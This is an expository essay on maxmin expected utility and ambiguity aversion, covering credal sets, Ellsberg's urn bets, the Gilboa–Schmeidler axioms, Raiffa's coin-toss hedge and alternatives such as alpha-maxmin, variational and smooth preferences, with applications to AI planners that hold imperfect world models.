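# Maxmin Expected Utility and the Case For and Against Ambiguity-Averse Planning

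## Planning with a set of probability distributions

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are unknown. An agent that follows it uses a set of probability distributions, where ordinary decision theory uses just one. It calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in 1989, though the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing by the worst case about forty years earlier. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) describe a version that uses losses instead of utilities as perhaps the best-studied way of deciding with a set of distributions. AI researchers have adopted the rule for systems that must plan with a model of the world that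 nobody fully trusts. Its critics judge it by the standard of expected utility theory and think it irrational.

### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an act the agent could perform. Each column is a state, meaning a condition outside the agent's control, and exactly one state holds. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. Life on the boat has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying home has utility 100 either way. If the chance of a seaworthy boat is 50%, the expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, so the agent should sail. In general, for an act $A$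 that leads to outcome $O_j$ in state $S_j$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_j p(S_j)\,u(O_j),$$

and the theory tells the agent to choose an act for which this sum is largest.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that the 50% can come from the agent's own preferences. He started with only a ranking of acts and required it to obey certain axioms, such as completeness and transitivity. He proved that any agent whose ranking obeys them has a probability distribution over states and a utility function over outcomes such that it ranks one act above another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The distribution is unique, and so is the utility function once its zero and unit are fixed. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, only to choose as if it did. An agent who obeys all the axioms therefore behaves as though it had a single distribution, however little it knows.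 Anyone who wants a set of distributions to affect choice has to give up an axiom, usually the sure-thing principle.

Savage (1988), in *The sure-thing principle*, a reprint from his 1954 book, introduces the idea with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

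He left this version informal, as Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, and used it to motivate several of his axioms. Almost all decision theorists now use the name for just one, the axiom that a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes they share. Suppose the businessman is comparing two contracts that differ only if the Republican wins. If the Democrat wins, both contracts lapse and he gets his deposit back. Now suppose both contracts are changed so that he loses the deposit when they lapse. The axiom requires him to keep preferring whichever contract he preferred before.

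The businessman's original reasoning follows in two steps. The first is to compare not buying with a plan to buy only if the Republican wins. The two have the same outcome if the Democrat wins, so that case can't matter, and the plan is better because he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. The second is to compare that plan with buying whoever wins. These have the same outcome if the Republican wins, and buying whoever wins is better because he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. Since preferences are transitive, he prefers buying to not buying.

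### Risk and ambiguity

A bet on a fair coin is risky in the sense that the bettor knows the probabilities but not the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reserves "ambiguous" for prospects whose probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Many writers call this kind of ambiguity Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

Risk aversion is different from ambiguity aversion. It is a dislike of spread in the outcomes, and expected utility theory allows for it, because an extra dollar can be worth less to someone who already has many. Thoma gives the example of an agent with $100 whose utility for money is its square root. Someone offers her an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125. On average she would gain $12.50, but the expected utility of the gamble is 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √225 = 7.5, while the utility of keeping her $100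 is √100 = 10, so she turns it down. She knows all the probabilities and maximises expected utility, so her choice is consistent with Savage's theory.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones when the options are otherwise similar. Thoma takes an example from the economists Colin Camerer and Martin Weber. You have flipped one coin thousands of times and concluded that it is fair. You have flipped a second coin twice and seen one head and one tail. Many people would put the chance of heads at one half for both coins, but still prefer to bet on the first. The shape of their utility function can't explain this, because the two bets offer the same prizes. A person could have or lack this preference regardless of how averse to risk they are. A single distribution gives heads the same probability of one half whether you have watched thousands of flips or have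 no idea, so it makes the two bets worth exactly the same.

### Credal sets

Sets of distributions can represent the difference between the two coins. The well-tested coin gets a set with one member, which puts the chance of heads at 0.5, and the other coin gets a wider set. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such sets credal sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the usual definition of a credal set as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so there is always a worst member and not just a sequence of worse and worse ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent the beliefs of a single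 agent.

Take a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket that pays 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails. Under the most pessimistic member of the set the ticket is worth 4, and under the most optimistic it is worth 6. These are its lower and upper expectations. For a credal set $\mathcal{M}$ and a bet $f$ that pays $f(x)$ in state $x$,

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_x p(x) f(x), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_x p(x) f(x).$$

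A second ticket, which pays 10 on tails, also has a lower expectation of 4. But someone who holds both tickets gets 10 for certain, so the lower expectation of the pair is 10, not 4 + 4 = 8. Unlike ordinary expectations, lower expectations may not add up, because the distribution that is worst for the first ticket (heads at 0.4) is best for the second. The worst distribution therefore depends on what the agent holds, and this dependence causes much of the trouble with the maxmin rule.

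According to *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025), the lower expectations of all bets determine the credal set exactly, and a linear program can compute each lower expectation when there are finitely many states. Requiring the set to be convex does not affect worst-case evaluations, because a bet's expectation under a mixture of distributions lies between its expectations under the distributions being mixed. For example, if an agent starts with only two distributions, heads at 0.4 and heads at 0.6, adding every distribution between them does not change any lower expectation.

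### World models and policies

An artificial planner faces the same sort of choice spread out over time. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action in its current state, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less.

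The agent rarely knows the true transition probabilities and instead has an approximation to them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls this approximation a "world model", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the term to cover forecasts of reward as well. A "state" in a Markov decision process is a situation the agent passes through, whereas for Savage it is a complete way the world might be. Otherwise the two frameworks correspond directly. A policy is an act, its value is an expected utility, and the world model supplies the probabilities.

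A planner can end up with several world models because it has too little data. A robot that has tried a manoeuvre ten times and slipped three times can hardly tell a slip rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4, so a range describes what it knows better than a single number does. A planner can also have several models because rival theories may fit the data equally well but disagree about actions nobody has tried. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) assigns each theory a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. This works if the agent has reasonable probabilities to start from, but without them it has only the list of theories.

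Planning is hardest when all of the planner's models are wrong. Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, an assumption known as realizability. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, consider this assumption implausible outside the laboratory, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complicated. An agent whose hypotheses are all false can still update by Bayes' rule, and may become confident in one of them.

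Kosoy and Pathak explain the difficulty with a game between two players, Alice and Bob, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. A strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may lie outside $H$. In that case, if Alice plays a strategy from $H$, Bob has to play one from outside it to do well, and Alice then faces an opponent she had ruled out. Kosoy and Pathak therefore allow incomplete hypotheses, which specify some features of the environment and let an imagined adversary, usually called Nature in economics, choose the rest. Each hypothesis then assigns to every action a credal set of distributions over outcomes. The value of the action is the lower expectation of its reward over that set, calculated as in the example of the ticket on the coin.

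All three kinds of ignorance therefore lead to a credal set, but the sets are not equally trustworthy. The lower expectation is a guarantee only if the true distribution is in the set. A credal set has an advantage over a short list of exact models because it can contain the true distribution even if the planner could never have written that distribution down. But someone still has to decide how wide to make the set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, names handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty as a key challenge for the world model. At the far end of its range of options, the system has no world model and must be safe in every possible world, a standard that presumably very few useful plans would meet.

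### Three ways to choose from one set

A set of probability distributions doesn't by itself determine which plan to choose. In the boat example, suppose that two surveyors have inspected the boat. The first puts the chance that it is seaworthy at 0.7, the second at 0.3. Each surveyor's opinion is a small world model, and with Thoma's utilities, the two plans have the following expected utilities under each model.

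| Plan | Expected utility, first model (0.7) | Expected utility, second model (0.3) | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 146 | 74 | 110 | 74 | 26 |
| Stay home | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46 |

Averaging with equal weights gives 110 for sailing and 100 for staying home, so the agent sails. The maxmin rule compares the worst cases, 74 for sailing and 100 for staying home, so the agent stays home. Minimax regret selects the plan with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best plan under the same model. Sailing falls short by at most 26 (if the second surveyor is right) and staying home by at most 46 (if the first is), so the agent sails.

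Averaging and regret agree here only because of the weights. If the first surveyor has a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7, the average for sailing drops to 95.6. The averaging agent then stays home too, while the regret-minimising agent still sails because it doesn't use the weights. So any two of the three rules can disagree about the same pair of plans.

The maxmin agent's choice is also a little troubling because the 146 played no part in it. If sailing were worth 1,000 under the first model, the agent would still stay home because of a surveyor it has no particular reason to believe. On the other hand, a planner that searches through millions of policies may well choose one that looks good only because its world model is wrong about it, a failure known as model exploitation. Some pessimism about high estimates might then be the right correction. Is worst-case choice over a set a sound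 rule for a planner, or is it mistaken despite seeming cautious?

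## Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin expected utility rule

### Four bets on one urn

Preferring to bet on heads with a well-tested coin rather than an unfamiliar one is consistent with expected utility theory, because the bettor may think the unfamiliar coin slightly favours tails. Ruling out that explanation takes at least two choices, and the standard pair comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

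An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in a proportion you don't know. (Ellsberg made red the known colour, but the logic is the same.) You draw one ball at random. A winning bet yields 10 units of utility and a losing bet yields 0.

| Bet | Black (30 balls) | Red | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
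| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2/3 |

You choose between betting on black and betting on red, and then between betting on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". Most people pick black over red, and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", so both times they choose the bet whose chance they know. They do this even though the midpoint of the range for red is 1/3, the same as the known chance of black. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that there is no reason to expect more balls of one unknown colour than of the other.

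No probability distribution fits both choices. If an agent had one, its two preferences would require

$$10\,p(\text{black}) > 10\,p(\text{red}), \quad\text{so}\quad p(\text{black}) > p(\text{red}),$$

$$10\,[p(\text{red}) + p(\text{yellow})] > 10\,[p(\text{black}) + p(\text{yellow})], \quad\text{so}\quad p(\text{red}) > p(\text{black}).$$

As with the two coins, risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

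The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. The bets on black and on red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that shared payoff from 0 to 10 turns them into the bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". The principle requires the preference to stay the same when a shared payoff changes, but here it reverses. Someone might want it to reverse because adding yellow to the bet on red turns an unknown number of winning balls into exactly 60, while adding yellow to the bet on black turns exactly 30 into an unknown number. Yellow is worth more to someone who already holds red, and the principle doesn't allow outcomes in different states to complement each other in this way. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after he had explained the conflict.

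Plain pessimism about outcomes doesn't explain the choices either. All four bets could pay nothing, so an agent that looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between them. The maxmin rule is pessimistic about probabilities instead. It values an act $f$ at its lower expectation over the credal set $\mathcal{M}$,

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

and the agent chooses an act with the highest value. For the urn, $\mathcal{M}$ contains every distribution with $p(\text{black}) = 1/3$, $p(\text{red}) = r$ and $p(\text{yellow}) = 2/3 - r$, where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

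The bet on black has expected utility 10/3 whatever $r$ is. The bet on red has expected utility $10r$, which is lowest at $r = 0$, so its value is 0. "Black or yellow" has expected utility $10(1 - r)$, which is lowest at $r = 2/3$, so its value is 10/3. "Red or yellow" is always worth 20/3. So the agent prefers black to red (10/3 against 0) and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" (20/3 against 10/3), which is the usual pattern of choices.

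The agent evaluates the bet on red as if the urn had no red balls, and the bet on "black or yellow" as if the urn had no yellow balls. If the agent used either assumption for all four bets, it would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser and would obey the sure-thing principle. It violates the principle because the worst distribution changes with the bet.

### What the maxmin rule assumes

Fitting four bets is a weak test, and several other formulas pass it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proved a stronger result in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which was published in a journal in 1989. They identified exactly which preferences the maxmin rule can represent, as Savage had done for expected utility.

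They borrowed a device from the economists Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. An act assigns each state a lottery with known chances, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, instead of a single outcome. This makes it possible to mix acts. In every state, a half-and-half mixture of $f$ and $g$ gives the agent a 50% chance of what $f$ yields there and a 50% chance of what $g$ yields. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so its value doesn't depend on anything ambiguous.

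Gilboa and Schmeidler used six axioms, of which four are common in decision theory. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. Its preferences are continuous, so if $f$ is better than $g$, mixing a small enough chance of something terrible into $f$ still leaves it better than $g$. They are also monotonic, so if $f$ yields something at least as good as $g$ in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$. Finally, the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

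The fifth axiom, certainty independence, weakens the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under full independence, if you prefer $f$ to $g$, you also prefer a mixture of $f$ with any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. Full independence plays the role of the sure-thing principle when acts yield lotteries, and the maxmin agent's choices in the urn example violate it. Let $f$ be the bet on black, $g$ the bet on red and $h$ the bet on yellow. The agent prefers $f$ to $g$. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow is worth 5 units if the ball is black or yellow, and its lowest expected utility is 5/3. The same mixture of red and yellow is worth 5 units if the ball is red or yellow, and its expected utility is 10/3 under every distribution, so the agent prefers the mixture containing $g$ to the one containing $f$.

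Certainty independence requires mixing with $h$ to preserve the preference only when $h$ is a constant act. If $h$ is worth 4 units for certain, the half-and-half mixture with black has value 5/3 + 2 = 3.67 and the one with red has value 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent still prefers the mixture with black. The constant adds the same amount to an act's expected utility under every distribution, so the act's worst distribution stays the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought people would accept this axiom more readily than full independence, partly because a mixture with a constant is easier to picture. They objected that full independence ignores hedging.

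The last axiom, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. If an agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. The bets on red and on yellow both have a maxmin value of 0, but their half-and-half mixture has a value of 10/3. Fewer red balls would mean more yellow ones, so each bet insures the other. *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) describes the axiom as a preference for smoother utility across states. This differs from risk aversion because the payoffs are already in units of utility. An expected utility maximiser satisfies the axiom trivially, because it values a mixture of two equally good acts exactly as much as either one.

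The roulette wheels arguably bring known probabilities into a theory that is supposed to do without them. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues derived the same rule without the wheels, for acts with ordinary outcomes. Without lotteries an agent can't mix two acts, so they used ladders of prizes to define when one prize is halfway between two others in utility. To build a ladder, they chose an event and a fixed change in the prize the agent gets if it happens. Each step up the ladder improves the prize the agent gets if the event doesn't happen by just enough to make up for that change. All the steps on a ladder are then the same size in utility, so counting them measures utility differences. With these ladders they could restate both certainty independence and uncertainty aversion without mentioning chances.

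### The theorem and why it holds

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a nonempty, closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that

$$f \text{ is at least as good as } g \iff \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

The sums are for finitely many states, but the theorem is more general. The utility function is unique once its zero and unit are fixed, as in Savage's theorem. The set $C$ is also unique.

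The proof starts with constant acts. For these, certainty independence is the same as full independence, so the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provides a utility function. Every other act is exactly as good as some constant act, so it can be assigned that constant act's utility as its value. Each act can then be written as a list of utilities, one per state, and its value is a function $I$ of that list.

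The axioms give $I$ a simple shape. By certainty independence, adding 3 to every number in the list adds 3 to the value, and doubling every number doubles it. Uncertainty aversion then gives

$$I(a + b) \ge I(a) + I(b)$$

for any two lists $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are equally good, their half-and-half mixture is at least as good as either, and doubling everything gives the inequality. If $b$ is worse, add a constant to it until the two are equally good, apply the same argument, and subtract the constant again.

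The graph of a function like this is a roof made of flat panels (possibly infinitely many) that meet at the origin. For example, if a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an act worth $x$ on heads and $y$ on tails has a value equal to the smaller of $0.4x + 0.6y$ and $0.6x + 0.4y$. Each expression gives one panel, and the two panels meet along the ridge where $x = y$. In general, for any point of the roof, some plane through the origin touches the roof there and is nowhere below it. The plane's height is a weighted sum of the utilities in the list. The weights are non-negative by monotonicity, and they add up to one because a sure gain of 1 is worth 1 and a sure loss of 1 is worth −1, so they form a probability distribution. The expected utility under this distribution equals $I$ at the point where the plane touches the roof and is at least $I$ everywhere else. The distributions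 for all such points, together with their mixtures and limits, form a closed convex set whose lowest expected utility is always $I$.

The set is unique because two different sets can't represent the same preferences. If two sets differ, one contains a distribution that the other lacks, so there is a bet whose lowest expected utility differs between them. Suppose one set has the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 10 on heads is worth 4 with the narrower set and 3 with the wider one. An agent with the narrower set would prefer the ticket to a sure 3.5, while an agent with the wider set would prefer the 3.5. Uniqueness also requires the axiom that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, because any set would fit an agent that was.

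### Inferred sets and given sets

The theorem starts from the agent's preferences, and $C$ is whatever set makes the formula reproduce them, so it needn't be the set of distributions that the agent's evidence allows. Ellsberg's account of the urn shows how much the two sets can differ.

Ellsberg considered a second problem, with one urn containing 50 red and 50 black balls and another containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. (Frank Knight had considered the same comparison and concluded that someone facing the unknown urn would have to act as if the chances were equal.) Ellsberg noticed that many people stick with the known urn even when it has only 49 balls of the winning colour, but they switch if the known odds get bad enough. A maxmin agent whose set of priors included every possible composition of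 the unknown urn would never switch as long as the known urn had at least one winning ball, since the unknown urn might have none.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people compromise between their best estimate and the worst case. They have an estimated distribution $p_0$, a set $\mathcal{M}$ of distributions they can't reasonably exclude, and a degree of confidence $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They value an act at

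$$\rho\,E_{p_0}[u(f)] + (1 - \rho)\min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p[u(f)].$$

In the three-colour problem, let the estimate be 1/3 for each colour and $\rho$ be 1/4. The bet on red is then worth 1/4 × 10/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.83. This is equivalent to applying the maxmin rule to a smaller set. If we move every distribution in $\mathcal{M}$ a quarter of the way towards the estimate, the chance of red ranges from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected utility of the bet on red is then 10/12, or 0.83, and the two calculations also give the same values for the other bets. By the theorem, $C$ for this agent is the smaller set, even though the agent knows that the urn might contain no red balls.

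So $C$ reflects both how little the agent knows and how much that bothers it, and we can't separate the two by observing choices alone. A confident agent with poor evidence and a nervous agent with better evidence could have the same $C$. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) mention an interpretation on which the set represents only the agent's attitude to ambiguity, and a bigger set means more aversion.

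An AI planner, by contrast, has no existing preferences over policies from which anyone could infer a set. Its designers build a set from confidence intervals, rival theories or whatever else they have, and the planner applies the formula to it. One direction of the theorem still applies, since a planner that follows the formula will satisfy the axioms. If the designers find the axioms appealing, they have a reason to want a rule of this form, but no reason to prefer one set over another.

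Gilboa and Schmeidler offered two readings of $C$. It could extend the Bayesian model of an agent from a single subjective distribution to a set of them, or it could be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their axioms imply Wald's worst-case criterion. The planner fits the second reading, so its set may leave out the true distribution. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, follows other economists in calling this problem misspecification and keeping "ambiguity" for doubt about which member of the set is correct. A set inferred from an agent's preferences doesn't have this problem, because it can be wrong only about those preferences.

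### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone with a fair coin can get rid of the ambiguity. Take again the unfamiliar coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For 0.50 you can buy a ticket that pays 1.10 if it lands heads, or one that pays 1.10 if it lands tails. (Count money as utility.) The worst case for the heads ticket is a 0.4 chance of winning, so its value is

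$$0.4 \times 1.10 - 0.50 = -0.06.$$

By symmetry the tails ticket is also worth −0.06, and a maxmin agent that considers each ticket separately refuses both. Now let it toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to buy. If $p$ is the unfamiliar coin's chance of heads, the agent wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.50 = 0.05 under every distribution in the set. So by its own rule the agent should toss the coin and buy a ticket. It doesn't have to buy both tickets to get a hedge, although that would be better still, with a certain profit of 0.10.

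The same objection applies to Ellsberg's urns. Someone who may bet on red or yellow can toss a coin to choose between them and win with probability exactly 1/3, the same as betting on black. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) makes the objection stronger in its experiment, which uses a known urn with 49 white balls out of 100 and an unknown urn with green and yellow balls. Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 50% whichever colour is drawn, so betting on white, at 49%, is strictly worse.

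Kuzmics had already used a theorem of Wald's to show that if an agent can randomise, is committed to the result, and never picks an act when another is better in every state, then any choice it makes out of ambiguity aversion is one that an expected utility maximiser could also have made. In the ticket example, no way of randomising can guarantee more than 0.05, because both tickets are worth 0.05 if the unfamiliar coin is fair. An expected utility maximiser who thinks the coin is fair would therefore be happy to do what the maxmin agent does.

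But the distribution that makes the agent look like an expected utility maximiser depends on what is on offer. Suppose only the heads ticket is for sale. The maxmin agent refuses it, as would an expected utility maximiser who puts the chance of heads below 0.45. On another occasion, with the same information, only the tails ticket is for sale. The agent refuses that too, but an expected utility maximiser would do so only if they put the chance of heads above 0.55. No single distribution fits both refusals, and a fair coin doesn't help, because the agent could only use it to randomise between buying a ticket and not buying one. Ellsberg noticed this limit to the objection, remarking in a footnote that his questions never let people choose a colour freely, and that if they could, tossing a coin might affect their choices.

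Even with both tickets for sale, the hedge can fail. The calculation that gave 0.05 assumes that $p$ is the same however the fair coin lands. In other words, it assumes that nature has to pick the worst distribution before the toss, or at least without seeing it. If $E_p[H]$ and $E_p[T]$ are the expected gains from the heads and tails tickets, then the randomised purchase has the value

$$\min_p \left( \tfrac{1}{2} E_p[H] + \tfrac{1}{2} E_p[T] \right) = 0.05.$$

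If nature moves after the toss, it can choose $p = 0.4$ when the agent buys the heads ticket and $p = 0.6$ when the agent buys the tails ticket. The value is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \min_p E_p[H] + \tfrac{1}{2} \min_p E_p[T] = -0.06,$$

and randomising has gained nothing. Which formula is right depends on the situation. A coin with a fixed bias can't respond to the toss, but a bookmaker who picks the coin after you have picked your ticket can. Likewise, a robot that chooses at random between two routes has a hedge against a patch of ice on one of them, but not against someone who watches which way it goes and then blocks the road.

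The agent's own later choices can also undo the hedge. Suppose the agent tosses the fair coin and the result is to buy the heads ticket. If it then applies the maxmin rule again, it values the ticket at −0.06 and won't buy it. Kuzmics and colleagues note that such an agent might toss the coin again, dislike the new result too, and continue forever. The agent can benefit from Raiffa's hedge only if it can commit to the result of the toss.

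Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't settle the matter, because in their mixtures the randomising happens after the state is fixed. Akita and Nakamura call this ex post randomisation, and they think only it is a hedge, unlike ex ante randomisation, which happens before the state is realised. They imagine someone who knows little about Athens or Beijing and can bet that the temperature in one of the cities is at least 20°C. If she tosses a coin beforehand to choose between the two bets, she is left with an ambiguous bet whichever way it lands. The toss may even make things worse, because two temperatures now matter to her instead of one.

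Their model explains this by letting her choose her credal set. A smaller set takes more resources, such as the effort of ruling distributions out. For a bet on Athens alone, she can put all her effort into Athens. Before a coin toss between the bets, she has to choose one set for both, so she either puts in more effort or has a set that suits each bet less well. She therefore never prefers the toss to the better of the two bets. This is the opposite of Raiffa's advice, but it depends on Akita and Nakamura's assumption that she evaluates whichever bet she ends up with by its own worst case. Raiffa would presumably reject that assumption for a coin whose bias is already fixed.

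The dispute matters in *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), where an employer benefits from leaving a worker unsure which of several payment schemes applies. The employer can exploit the worker's ambiguity aversion only if the worker can't randomise between actions. The paper also cites Sophie Bade's assumption that agents should not revise their beliefs after a signal unrelated to the environment, such as an independent coin toss. This favours Raiffa's critics, because an agent that obeys it has the same credal set after the toss as before, and so still values the ticket at −0.06.

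For a planner, at least, these are mostly design questions. Its designers can give it a random number generator and make it carry out the policy it has chosen, but they still have to decide whether the unknown part of the world could react to the planner's actions.

### Softer rules

Formenti notes that the maxmin rule treats all the distributions in the set alike and gives no weight to those outside it. Economists have proposed several less extreme rules, three of which are common.

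The alpha-maxmin rule gives some weight to the best case. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(f) = \alpha \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)] + (1 - \alpha) \max_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)].$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the maxmin rule. In the three-colour urn, the chance of red can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so the bet on red is worth $(1 - \alpha) \times 20/3$. This is less than the 10/3 for black exactly when $\alpha$ is above 1/2, and the same threshold applies to the other pair of bets. So an agent with $\alpha$ above 1/2 makes the usual choices, and one with $\alpha$ below 1/2 makes the opposite ones, as a minority of people do.

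The rule is still used for policy problems. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to a 2004 paper by Ghirardato and co-authors and applies it to a planner protecting buildings from an earthquake. Suppose there are three buildings and enough money to protect two completely. If the planner does that, exactly one building collapses. If the planner spreads the money evenly, each building has a 1/3 chance of collapsing, and the expected number of collapses is still one. But if nobody knows how the collapses are correlated, it could be that exactly one building always falls, or that there is a 1/3 chance of losing all three. The fairer allocation is therefore more ambiguous, and in the paper's framework, planners who favour it have to be fond of ambiguity or of risk.

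Variational preferences replace the sharp edge of the set with a penalty. The agent considers every distribution, but each one has a cost $c(p) \ge 0$, which is higher for distributions it finds less plausible:

$$V(f) = \min_{p} \left\{ E_p[u(f)] + c(p) \right\}.$$

This rule adds a penalty to the expected utility under each distribution, with larger penalties for less plausible distributions, and then takes the minimum. A penalty of zero inside $C$ and infinity outside it gives the maxmin rule. For the urn, suppose the penalty is infinite unless the chance of black is 1/3, and is otherwise $30(r - 1/3)^2$, where $r$ is the chance of red. For the bet on red, $10r + 30(r - 1/3)^2$ is smallest at $r = 1/6$, so the bet is worth 10/6 + 30/36 = 2.5.

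Multiplier preferences, a popular special case, make the penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the reference gives each colour a chance of 1/3, this penalty can't produce Ellsberg's pattern. Swapping black and red changes neither the reference nor the divergence, so a bet on red is worth the same as a bet on black. To produce the pattern, the penalty has to treat the colour whose share the agent knows differently from the other two.

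Variational preferences also make caution depend on the stakes. With the penalty of $30(r - 1/3)^2$, the bet on red is worth 25% of its prize when the prize is 10 units and about 32% when it is 2 units, compared with 33% at the best estimate. Under the maxmin rule, the fraction would be the same for any prize because of certainty independence. Variational preferences can therefore describe the cautious agent Ellsberg imagined, who would trust its best guess when betting pennies but want to know more when the stakes were important.

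The smooth model, due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji in 2005, averages over distributions. The agent has a weight $\mu(p)$ for each distribution, as a Bayesian would, and a function $\phi$ that increases and is concave (it rises less and less steeply):

$$V(f) = \sum_{p} \mu(p)\,\phi\!\left( E_p[u(f)] \right).$$

If $\phi$ is linear, this rule ranks acts by ordinary expected utility. If $\phi$ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies across distributions, much as a risk-averse person dislikes payoffs that vary across states. As $\phi$ becomes more concave, the rule approaches ranking acts by their lowest expected utility among the distributions with positive weight.

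The table compares the rules on the urn. The alpha-maxmin column uses $\alpha = 3/4$, and the variational column uses the penalty above. In the smooth model, the agent gives equal weight to an urn with no red balls and an urn with no yellow balls. Its $\phi$ is the square root, so the values are squared to convert them back into units of utility.

| Bet | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin | Variational | Smooth |
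|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 5.00 | 5.83 | 6.22 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

All four rules give Ellsberg's pattern, so the urn is no evidence for the maxmin rule over the others. The rules can lead to different choices when an act is very good under some distributions. In the boat example, where sailing was worth 146 or 74 and staying home 100, the maxmin agent ignored the 146 and stayed home. A smooth agent with equal weights and $\phi(x) = -1/x$, which is quite sharply curved, values sailing at 98 and also stays home. But if the 146 becomes 1,000, the smooth agent values sailing at 138 and sails, while the maxmin agent still stays home.

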